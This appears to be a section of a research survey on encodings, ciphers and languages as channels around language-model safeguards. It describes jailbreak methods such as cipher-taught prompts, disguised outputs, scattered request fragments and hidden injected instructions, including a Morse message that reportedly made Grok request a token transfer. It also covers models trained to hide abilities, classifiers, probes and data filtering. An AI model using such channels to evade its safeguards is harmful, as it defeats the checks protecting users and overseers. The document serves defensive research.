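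Fine-tuning also recovered abilities that the examples didn't cover. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and this often worked even when each area had its own password. If the same is true of codes, a tester could fine-tune a model to answer questions in some codes and then test it on others. It would still be hard to tell whether the model could already read the new codes or had learned to during the training. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't have this problem because they had built the hidden abilities into their models.

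Their experiments provide much less evidence about prompting. They warn that their models are a poor test of it because they made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking the ability. They also point out that a prompt can supply an ability instead of revealing it, for instance by including a French dictionary for a translation task. Evidence from real ciphers shows that prompting can matter a great deal, but unevenly. In *CipherBank*, for example, naming the cipher helped DeepSeek-R1 far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody knows either model's full ability, so we can't work out what share of it the hint recovered.

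Developers could test a channel search the same way, by training a model to read invented codes and giving it to a team that doesn't know them. If the team found 15 of 20 codes, for example, its detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. This rate might overstate how well the search finds real channels, because recent, deliberate training could make a planted code easier to bring out than one the model picked up from scattered web pages. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about their own models. In a small experiment, they found that models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later.

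### Estimating what the search has missed

A tester also needs to know when to stop. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of things that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next probe finds something new ≈ (number of channels seen exactly once) ÷ (number of probes)

Suppose a tester draws 500 codes at random from a large collection, tries each on a model, and sorts the ones the model can read into channels. If 12 channels turn up only once, the chance that the next code reveals a new channel is about 12 ÷ 500 = 2.4%. (This example is invented too.) Codes the model can't read still count towards the 500.

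This works because the tester was equally likely to draw the 500 codes in any order. The last code drawn reveals a new channel only if it is one of the 12 codes that each found a channel no other code found. Any of the 500 is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 12 in 500.

The estimate is fairly rough for a sample of this size. If another eight channels had turned up exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.5%. The estimate also doesn't measure how many channels remain or how dangerous they are. The missing 2.4% could be one channel that the tester was unlucky not to find, or 240 channels that each have a 0.01% chance of turning up.

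The method applies only if the tester draws each probe in the same way and independently of earlier results. Automated Capability Discovery breaks this condition because the scientist model sees earlier tasks and tries to propose something different, so nearly every task would appear only once. Lu and colleagues instead report the discovery rate directly. About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, but that rate applies only to GPT-4o's proposals and its own judgment of what is new.

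A tester who wants a Good–Turing estimate could run an open-ended search first and then draw a separate random sample from a fixed collection of codes. The estimate would apply only to that collection. If all 500 probes were letter ciphers, 2.4% would be a reasonable estimate for the next letter cipher, but the tester could not use it for invisible characters or Acehnese.

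## Training safeguards to cover encodings and languages

A developer can strip invisible characters from the input, but not Zulu or an alphabet that a user has just made up. Developers can instead leave such channels open and make the safeguards work in them, for example by training the model to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that in Anthropic's early experiments this training did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They instead trained separate classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs.

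### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic then builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on the listed subjects, both forbidden and permitted.
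2. The researchers produce many variants of each example. They translate it, paraphrase it, add known jailbreak techniques and combine several of these changes.
3. A model reads descriptions of known attacks and writes new ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

The second step matters most for encodings and languages. A forbidden request is still labeled forbidden after it is translated or encoded, so a classifier that has learned only English keywords will misclassify many of the examples.

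The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, or to make the model disguise its reply so that nobody could understand the reply without the prompt. The classifier only has to detect the attempt, and doesn't need to be able to decode the messages. The rule could also block a teacher who explains a cipher to the model and asks for practice messages.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops it if that likelihood is too high. In 1.17% of attacks in one automated test, it stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared.

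Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. No method in the 113 reports submitted did so for all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's. The attackers tried encodings, among other techniques, but had more success with rewording questions to sound innocent and with drawing out very long answers that happened to score well.

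The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. An improved version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals of real conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% more |

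Bounty programme participants never attacked this version, so their thousands of hours of testing were on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two kinds of attack that got past the older design. One scatters the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and has the model put them together. The other has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings.

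The disguised answer is written in a code that the prompt teaches, but the output classifier never receives the prompt. Anthropic therefore replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then checks the reply together with the prompt. It also helps against requests split into scattered pieces, because the model often reassembles the pieces as it answers.

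Disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two of these attacks. Guessing would give about 25%, so an attacker who used the second one would have got poor advice on chemistry. The gap between the two scores suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

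The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass roughly the most suspicious 10% to a larger one. Screening makes it practical to use a more capable classifier, which should help with encoded text. But if the small classifier can't decode a message, it may not pass it on.

### Reading the model's activations

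The final version uses a probe for the screening. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations (its internal numbers for each token). It never has to decode the message, because the model has already done so if it has understood it. The simplest kind is linear:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for a token, and p is the estimated probability of harm. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't stop a reply. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

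If the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores (before their conversion into probabilities):

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination did better than either part alone, since the two tend to make different mistakes. It could still fail on a code that only the guarded model can read. Suppose that the system blocks any positive score, and that the classifier finds the encoded text harmless and gives it −3. A probe score of 4 produces 0.85, and the system blocks the exchange. A probe score of 2 produces −0.25, so the exchange goes through although the probe was right. (These scores are invented.)

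Anthropic paid people to attack each design. A serious weakness here means an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Computing cost is relative to the older design:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
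| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer designs clearly cost less to run, but the evidence that they are more robust is weaker. If the exchange classifier were only as robust as the older design, a result this favourable to it would occur about 25% of the time. For the final design, the figure is about 15%. The evidence is better when the three newer designs are pooled. Together they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, a result that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. All of these comparisons are rough because the questions, payments and guarded models changed between tests.

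Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of that drop.

Google and Reflection AI have built probes to detect cyberattacks, with more mixed results on how far they generalise. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Better designs and more varied training data helped, and passing a probe's uncertain cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using the language model alone. Google now uses such probes in Gemini, but the researchers warn that they don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

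In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with a memory of earlier tokens on more than a million labelled passages. With both set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe also cut the estimated success rate of recorded attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, although the attackers had targeted the model without the probe and so had no chance to adapt to it. A probe can therefore outperform a capable language model even on ordinary text, which the language model can read. The probe's advantage should be larger on encoded text, provided that the signs of harm it has learned also appear there.

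### Does training on some codes protect others?

Sharma and colleagues tested this with 5,681 attacks that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training variants. Attack success fell from 86% to under 5%, so the classifiers must have learned more than how to recognize the variants they were trained on. However, the attacks included ciphers, translations and quite different techniques, so the result doesn't show how often unfamiliar ciphers alone would succeed.

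The output classifier did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Disguising the input in a new way doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of output, and some of the unfamiliar attacks made the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. Larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks than smaller ones, and training on more kinds of transformation generally helped.

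A more direct test comes from Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B to use different ciphers, trained one linear probe on several of the copies, and then tested it on ciphers it had not met. The table gives the share of harmful encoded requests that each safeguard caught:

| Cipher | In the probe's training? | Probe | Claude Sonnet, told to look for codes | OpenAI's moderation filter |
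|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters as ASCII numbers | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two random alphabets | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Verse, message in the first words of lines | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 0% |
| A third random alphabet | No | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Verse, message in the last words of lines | No | 99.3% | 80.7% | 0.2% |
| Letters as grid positions, with a keyword | No | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |

OpenAI's filter is weaker than the model it guards. Claude did well on messages that were visibly encrypted but poorly on those hidden in ordinary-looking verse. Its instructions were to reject encrypted messages, so a score of 100% doesn't mean it deciphered any of them.

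The probe's impressive results have a similar problem, because all the encoded requests in the test were harmful. A probe that had only learned to recognise encoded text would have scored just as well, and would also have blocked every harmless message in the same ciphers. The "new family" of ciphers, which writes letters as grid positions, is also a simple substitution, like the random alphabets in the training data. The probe did worst on the third random alphabet, even though that cipher most resembles the ones it had trained on.

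A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly, and adding more families improved it a little further. Studies of refusal training in natural languages suggest a similar pattern. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) reports that training in English alone is not enough. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that after training in 44 languages, attacks succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often in 16 other languages.

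He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, come closest to isolating what a probe needs. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and tried it on text in five ciphers, before and after fine-tuning the model to read them. The probe itself stayed the same. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, for which guessing gives 50%:

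| Text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cipher the model could not read | About 60% |
| Cipher the model had learned to read | Up to 98.85% |
| Plain text | 99.90% |

The probe became useful once the model could understand the message. This is almost exactly what a developer would want, since a code the model can't read is nearly harmless. It also shows that a probe, unlike a separate text classifier, can keep up with some increases in the model's abilities without retraining.

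Either of two differences might explain why He's probe needed no retraining when Youstra's did so poorly without ciphers in its training data. He's probe read every layer of the model, whereas Youstra's read one, and one of the training sets in He's paper consisted of disguised requests. Both experiments used models fine-tuned on a cipher, so they don't show how well a probe works on a code that the user explains in the prompt.

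Combinations of techniques are another weak point. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) used only 70 prompts to attack gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with well-known techniques other than encoding. One technique alone worked in one of seven categories of harm, and the best pair worked in five. Adding a third technique to the best pair made no difference, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' explanation that combined attacks overload the model. But their results suggest that a developer can't test each technique separately and assume that the model will resist them together. The same may well apply to a rare language written in a cipher, which is a good reason for Anthropic to include combinations in its training examples.

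### Where to put the check

A developer can check a message after decoding it, check the model's answer, or check the activations in between. Each option has its own way of failing:

| Check | Fails when | Harmless text most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decode or translate the input, then classify it | The model can read a code that the decoder can't | Any text the decoder can't read, if the developer blocks it |
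| Classify the output | The reply is also in code, or the harm lies in an action | Harmless answers that resemble forbidden ones |
| Read the activations | The model has not decoded the message yet, or represents harm differently in that channel | Technical writing full of sensitive terms |

Decoding a message before checking it works well for Base64 and other codes with a fixed rule. For languages, it depends on the translator, and translation software can change a request enough to obscure its meaning. For a code taught in the prompt, the decoder has to be as good as the model at following the user's explanation. A developer can avoid any gap in ability between the two by training the model to decode the message itself and then consider the rules, as o1 did with the ROT13 request. OpenAI reports that this kind of training generalised strongly to situations outside the training data. But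 the check then depends on the model's own judgment, which a separate classifier is meant to back up.

An exchange classifier checks the prompt and the answer together, so it can catch harmful answers that make sense only with the prompt. However, no output filter can be perfect without information about which codes the user can decode. An agent can also do harm without writing a harmful answer. Grok's reply to the Morse message was reportedly a plain request to transfer some tokens, which a classifier trained on weapons content would not flag.

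GPT-4 could decode rare alphabet shifts only by writing out the steps, so a probe that checked only the prompt might have missed a harmful request encoded this way. The probe would also have to run while the model reasoned and after any Python program returned the decoded text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that in some models the internal signs of harm are closely tied to the language of the request, so a probe trained on English might miss harmful requests in Yoruba that the model understands. Application developers who reach a model only through an API usually can't use probes, because they can't read its activations.

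Attackers could also look for wording that keeps a probe's score low. He et al. did not test their probe against such wording. They reduced false alarms by requiring several suspicious stretches of text instead of a single word, but long technical conversations could still set the probe off. Cunningham et al. found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

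An overall refusal rate can hide how often a classifier blocks harmless encoded text. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such text, such as a programmer's Base64 data or a student's cipher homework, and the classifier blocks 30% of those conversations, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. To find the problem, a tester would have to send harmless and harmful messages in the same code. That test would also show whether Youstra's probe detects harm or merely encoding.

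A classifier that passed this test would raise a channel's safeguard rate without changing its decoding rate. Claude can read Base64 equally well with the classifiers on or off, and it can still learn a new alphabet from the prompt. The number of channels therefore stays the same, but an attacker can do less harm through them. The classifiers cover only the subjects in the constitution, and they protect only the systems that run them. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers, and only the model's own refusals then limit the harm.

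## Removing a channel from the training data or the vocabulary

A developer could try to lower a channel's decoding rate, which classifiers leave unchanged, by removing the channel from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Most of the evidence on this comes from attempts to remove a subject, such as medicine, rather than a code or a language.

### Filtering medicine out of pretraining

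Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge, such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

Earlier filters dropped whole documents. Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens instead, since an article about farming may contain just one sentence about hepatitis:

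1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, which left about 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
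3. They used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which was cheap enough to run on all the training text. It reads in both directions, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing, depending on the words around it.

Two ways of using the labels were tried, masking and removal. Masking leaves a medical token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal doesn't train the model to predict the token either, and it replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never reads it.

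With removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Dropping whole documents gave about 1/30. The 7,000 is probably extrapolated below the smallest unfiltered model, since the sizes of the unfiltered models suggest that their compute spans a factor of only about 900.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. With token filtering, answers to common health questions scored roughly 10 to 20 times lower for correctness, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects hardly changed. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

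The filter has to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by deleting everything that looks remotely medical, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

### What would carry over to codes and languages

Text that uses some channels is easier to find than text about medicine. For example, a long Base64 string is recognisable from its characters alone. But a filter that removed only encoded text would leave explanations of ciphers, which give the rule in ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues suspected that such explanations helped GPT-4.

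Removal is the right method for a code, because masking would still let the model learn to decode it. Suppose a page contains the line "Uryyb means Hello". If the developer masks "Uryyb", the model doesn't learn to write it, but it still learns to predict "Hello" after reading it.

The compute figures also measure how well a model predicts text, while an input channel only requires that the model can read it. Translation systems can read many languages they can't write, so a model that predicts Swahili text poorly might still be able to follow an instruction in Swahili.

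The most important difference is that a model can work out a simple cipher from first principles, but not medical facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out one of *CipherBank*'s custom ciphers from three examples. A model that can spell and count has most of what it needs for ROT13, and no developer would want to remove those abilities. Languages are more like medicine, because a model can't work out from English that the Swahili word "mji" means "city". Filtering should therefore work better on languages than on codes, at least for languages with no close relatives in the training data.

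### How little text is enough

A language filter would have to be extremely thorough. The English model T5 was trained on text that had already been filtered to remove other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer estimated that only 0.22% of the remaining text was not English, with no single foreign language above 0.05%. Yet T5 did better than mBERT, a deliberately multilingual model, at identifying parts of speech in German and Portuguese. This shows that T5 had learned something about these languages, but not that it could follow instructions in them, which is much harder.

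According to Rathi and Radford, GPT-2 similarly picked up some basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

A developer could try to keep the foreign text and remove only the pages that connect it to English. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023) looked for such pages in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They found that 0.34% of the training passages contained at least one sentence with its translation, for a total of more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. Nobody had added these pairs on purpose.

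They then trained smaller models without the passages that contained these pairs. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse at translating from widely used languages into English, by 7.4 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to 100. The 8-billion-parameter model lost only 2–3 points in several tests. Larger models seem to depend less on ready-made translations, so removing these pairs is probably less useful for the models that matter most.

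*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for other tasks. Removing all bilingual documents left most scores within 1–2% of the baseline, though the models did consistently worse on one question-answering test. The models could still connect the languages after learning each from separate pages.

Researchers disagree about whether filtering gets easier or harder as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) predicts that larger models will need more accurate filters, citing evidence that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. Both could be right, because the first result depends on a filter that catches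 nearly everything. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so their results can't settle this.

### Removing Spanish from a small model

Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove a whole language, Spanish, from a model with 64 million parameters trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering out the Spanish stories worked if the filter was perfect, but the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few got through.

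Their alternative gives the unwanted language its own part of the network, which the developer later deletes. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes the same idea for knowledge about viruses:

1. Reserve a small part of the model for Spanish. Here it was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block of the network.
2. When a training example is labelled as Spanish, update only the reserved part.
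3. When an example is labelled as English, switch the reserved part off, so that the model learns to do without it.
4. When an example has no label, update the whole model.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The advantage is that unlabelled Spanish text also tends to update the reserved part, because the model has already started to store Spanish there. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as if it had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

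This is direct evidence that a developer can remove most of a language, but the test was easy. The data contained only the two languages, and the stories used simple words. The researchers measured only how well the model predicted Spanish, which doesn't show whether a larger model could still roughly understand a Spanish request from its knowledge of English or Italian.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

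In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a with-and-without comparison for a much larger model. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, while keeping general programming tasks. The test was Moonshot's own. It gave a model the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to exploit the flaw. The scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

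| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still very good at hacking.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot cut data from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, so the model kept whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. This case therefore did not test filtering from the start. Maier also notes that the hacking ability came from broad training on code, without anyone setting out to teach it.

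The same is likely to happen with codes. Reading ROT13 takes mostly spelling and counting, just as exploiting a flaw takes mostly general programming skill, and in both cases the developer wants to keep the general skill.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires training a new model, which is very expensive. Unlearning changes an existing model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability. One well-known method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that its activations turn into noise on unwanted text but stay the same on other text.

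The ability usually comes back quickly. Both Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on the removed subject until they predicted it as well as an ordinary model. This table gives the amount of text that took, as a multiple of the amount for RMU in the same study:

| Method | Removed subject | Text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Biology or medicine | 1 |
| Dropping documents | Medicine | 1.5 |
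| Masking tokens | Medicine | 3 |
| Removing tokens | Medicine | 13 |
| Dropping biology articles | Biology | 6.5 |
| Dropping biology and related articles | Biology | 7 |
| Reserving and deleting part of the model | Biology | 7 |

The two studies disagree about how durable document filtering is. One reason may be that medical passages are scattered through general web pages, so more of them got past the filter. A filter in *DETER* (2026), for example, would leave 15% of medical documents in the training text at its best F1 score.

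Anyone can try such retraining on Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot AI offers the weights for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Users of a closed model can retrain it only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

Several studies of unlearning across languages are relevant here because each language is another channel to the same fact, although these studies removed facts and left the languages in place. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script. A fact that a model had unlearned in one language could still come out in another, sometimes just because the researchers asked for the answer in a different language. Unlearning the fact in every language did more damage to unrelated abilities. Choosing the training languages carefully reduced what the model still revealed in untrained languages by 8–27% compared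 with choosing them evenly.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning mostly changes a model's later layers, which produce the answer, and leaves the knowledge largely intact. Adding a single direction to the activations brought back 50% of the unlearned facts in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. A model that has unlearned a code could likewise still decode the message internally but no longer print it. A tester who looked only at the replies would then wrongly conclude that the channel was closed.

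*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning in the early layers ruins a model's general multilingual abilities. That would close many language channels at once, including ones the developer wants to keep. The paper's method targets intermediate layers instead, and removed facts in up to 12 languages after training on three.

### Deleting tokens from the vocabulary

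A developer could also delete a channel's tokens from the tokenizer's vocabulary. With a byte-level tokenizer, this wouldn't keep the text out, even for a language with its own script. The tokenizer falls back on single bytes for anything that its longer tokens don't cover. If the Hindi tokens were deleted, the greeting नमस्ते would reach the model as 18 single bytes instead of a few longer tokens, and the tokenizer could still turn those bytes back into the same word.

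Whether the model can read those bytes depends on its training. If the developer trims the vocabulary first and then trains on Hindi text, the model will learn Hindi from bytes, though less efficiently. If the developer trims it after training, familiar words will appear in an unfamiliar form. This may not be much of an obstacle, since Qwen2.5 7B performed well on English split into single characters in *Broken Tokens?*. Hindi split into single bytes would probably be harder, because each character takes three bytes.

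The developer could remove the byte tokens as well, so that a placeholder replaces every unknown character. This does destroy the message, as it did for some non-Latin scripts in BERT and T5. It works only for characters that no wanted text uses:

| Text | Special tokens deleted, bytes kept | Special tokens and bytes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | Arrives as single bytes | Placeholders replace it |
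| Hindi in Latin letters | Arrives in shorter pieces | Arrives in shorter pieces |
| Swahili | Arrives in shorter pieces | Arrives in shorter pieces |
| Base64 | Arrives in shorter pieces | Arrives in shorter pieces |

Base64 and Swahili use characters that English and programming also need, so no choice of vocabulary can block them. Removing Devanagari wouldn't fully block Hindi either, because Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters. Removing the byte tokens would also leave the model unable to read any emoji, mathematical symbol or foreign name that the vocabulary doesn't list.

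### Models that do only one thing

Developers can make a model less likely to act on what it reads without changing its ability to read it. One method, JATMO, starts with a model that has not been trained to follow instructions and fine-tunes it for a single task. The resulting model should treat everything it receives as material for that task.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, trained three models this way to summarise groups of product reviews. They hid instructions among the reviews, asking the model to add a particular word or give the date, and tried 72 versions of each attack. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a reference, from 0 to 1:

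| Model | Hidden instructions followed | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, single task | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, single task | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5 4B, single task | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same task | 100% | 0.88 |

Single-task training clearly helped, but instructions in other languages and prompts that looked like computer code still sometimes worked. The models had seen many instructions in pretraining, and training on 1,500 examples of summaries didn't fully remove their tendency to follow them.

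Suri and McCrae conclude that better summarisers are easier to hijack. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, which gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an advantage on ROUGE-L. Without that model, the comparison includes only three small models.

A less restrictive design divides the input into two marked fields, one for instructions and one for data. The developer trains the model to follow only the instruction field, whatever language or code the data field contains. The application must remove copies of the markers from the data, or an outsider could fake an instruction field. The principle seems sound, since Aiersilan and colleagues blocked nearly all invisible instructions with a prompt alone.

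Separate fields protect a user from instructions hidden in a document, but they don't stop harmful requests from the user, who writes in the instruction field. They might not have worked for Grok either, since it reportedly only had to translate the Morse message.

### What removal would cost

Email attachments, images embedded in web pages and many login tokens use Base64, so a model trained without it would be worse at debugging the programs that handle them. A developer could lose much of the model's usefulness for this work and still not close the channel, because a model that can run Python can decode Base64 in one line.

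Removing a language does far more harm, because its speakers may have no other language to use the model in. A filter would also remove text it was meant to keep. In one collection of stories, about a quarter of the lines that Blevins and Zettlemoyer's classifier marked as foreign were English, and these lines often contained non-standard spelling or dialect. Deleting everything that is not clearly English could therefore also make the model worse at understanding English dialects.

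A model trained without Zulu might be easier to teach to reply that it can't read Zulu than a model that can half read it. That reply would be better than the bad guesses that models usually make in languages they don't know. Rathi and Radford found a similar effect when they trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions, so it could apparently recognise a subject that had been removed from its training.

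A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this to work against their method, as it already does against data filtering. A letter code requires only its table, but a language requires much more material, as Kalamang did, and the model reads it less well.

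## Whether a list of channels belongs in a model's specification

Removing a channel usually costs a developer something it wants to keep, so most channels will stay open. The developer then has to decide whether to write them down, and where. Developers publish three kinds of document about a model, and a statement about ROT13 would look different in each:

| Document | Contents | What it might contain about ROT13 |
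|---|---|---|
| Specification | How the developer wants the model to behave | The model follows the same safety rules in ROT13 as in English |
| Technical documentation | What the developer built, and how | The training data includes web forums, where people hide spoilers in ROT13 |
| Test report | What the model did in tests | On 1 December the model correctly decoded 291 of 300 ROT13 messages |

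Real documents often mix statements of intention with facts about how a model was built. For Llama 4, for example, Meta gives both the number of languages it intends the model to support and the number it used in pretraining.

### Inputs in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version defines valid input as a conversation, which is a list of messages (OpenAI, 2025). Each message has a role, such as developer or user, and its content is text, untrusted text, or other data such as images and audio. The definitions don't mention any language, script or encoding.

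The nearest thing to a rule about channels concerns authority. The model should look for instructions only in "unquoted plain text" in messages from OpenAI, the developer or the user. It should treat everything else, including quoted text, images and tool output, as information, unless someone with authority has told it otherwise.

"Plain text" is ambiguous here. To a programmer, it means characters without formatting, so a Base64 string qualifies. To a cryptographer, "plaintext" means a message before encryption, so a Base64 string arguably doesn't. OpenAI probably has the programmer's meaning in mind, but even then the rule gives odd results for encoded messages:

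- A user sends a question in Base64. If the model decodes it unaided, the question is part of the user's message and has the user's authority. If the model decodes it with Python, the question comes back as the output of a tool, which has no authority by default. Read literally, the rule would have the model answer the question only if it didn't use Python.
- A student pastes in an assignment that contains a hidden instruction in invisible characters. Unless the student puts the assignment in quotation marks, the instruction is unquoted text in the student's own message. It therefore has the student's authority, although the student has never seen it.

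OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also mentions new sections on supporting people's choices and following social norms. None of these additions is a rule about languages or encodings.

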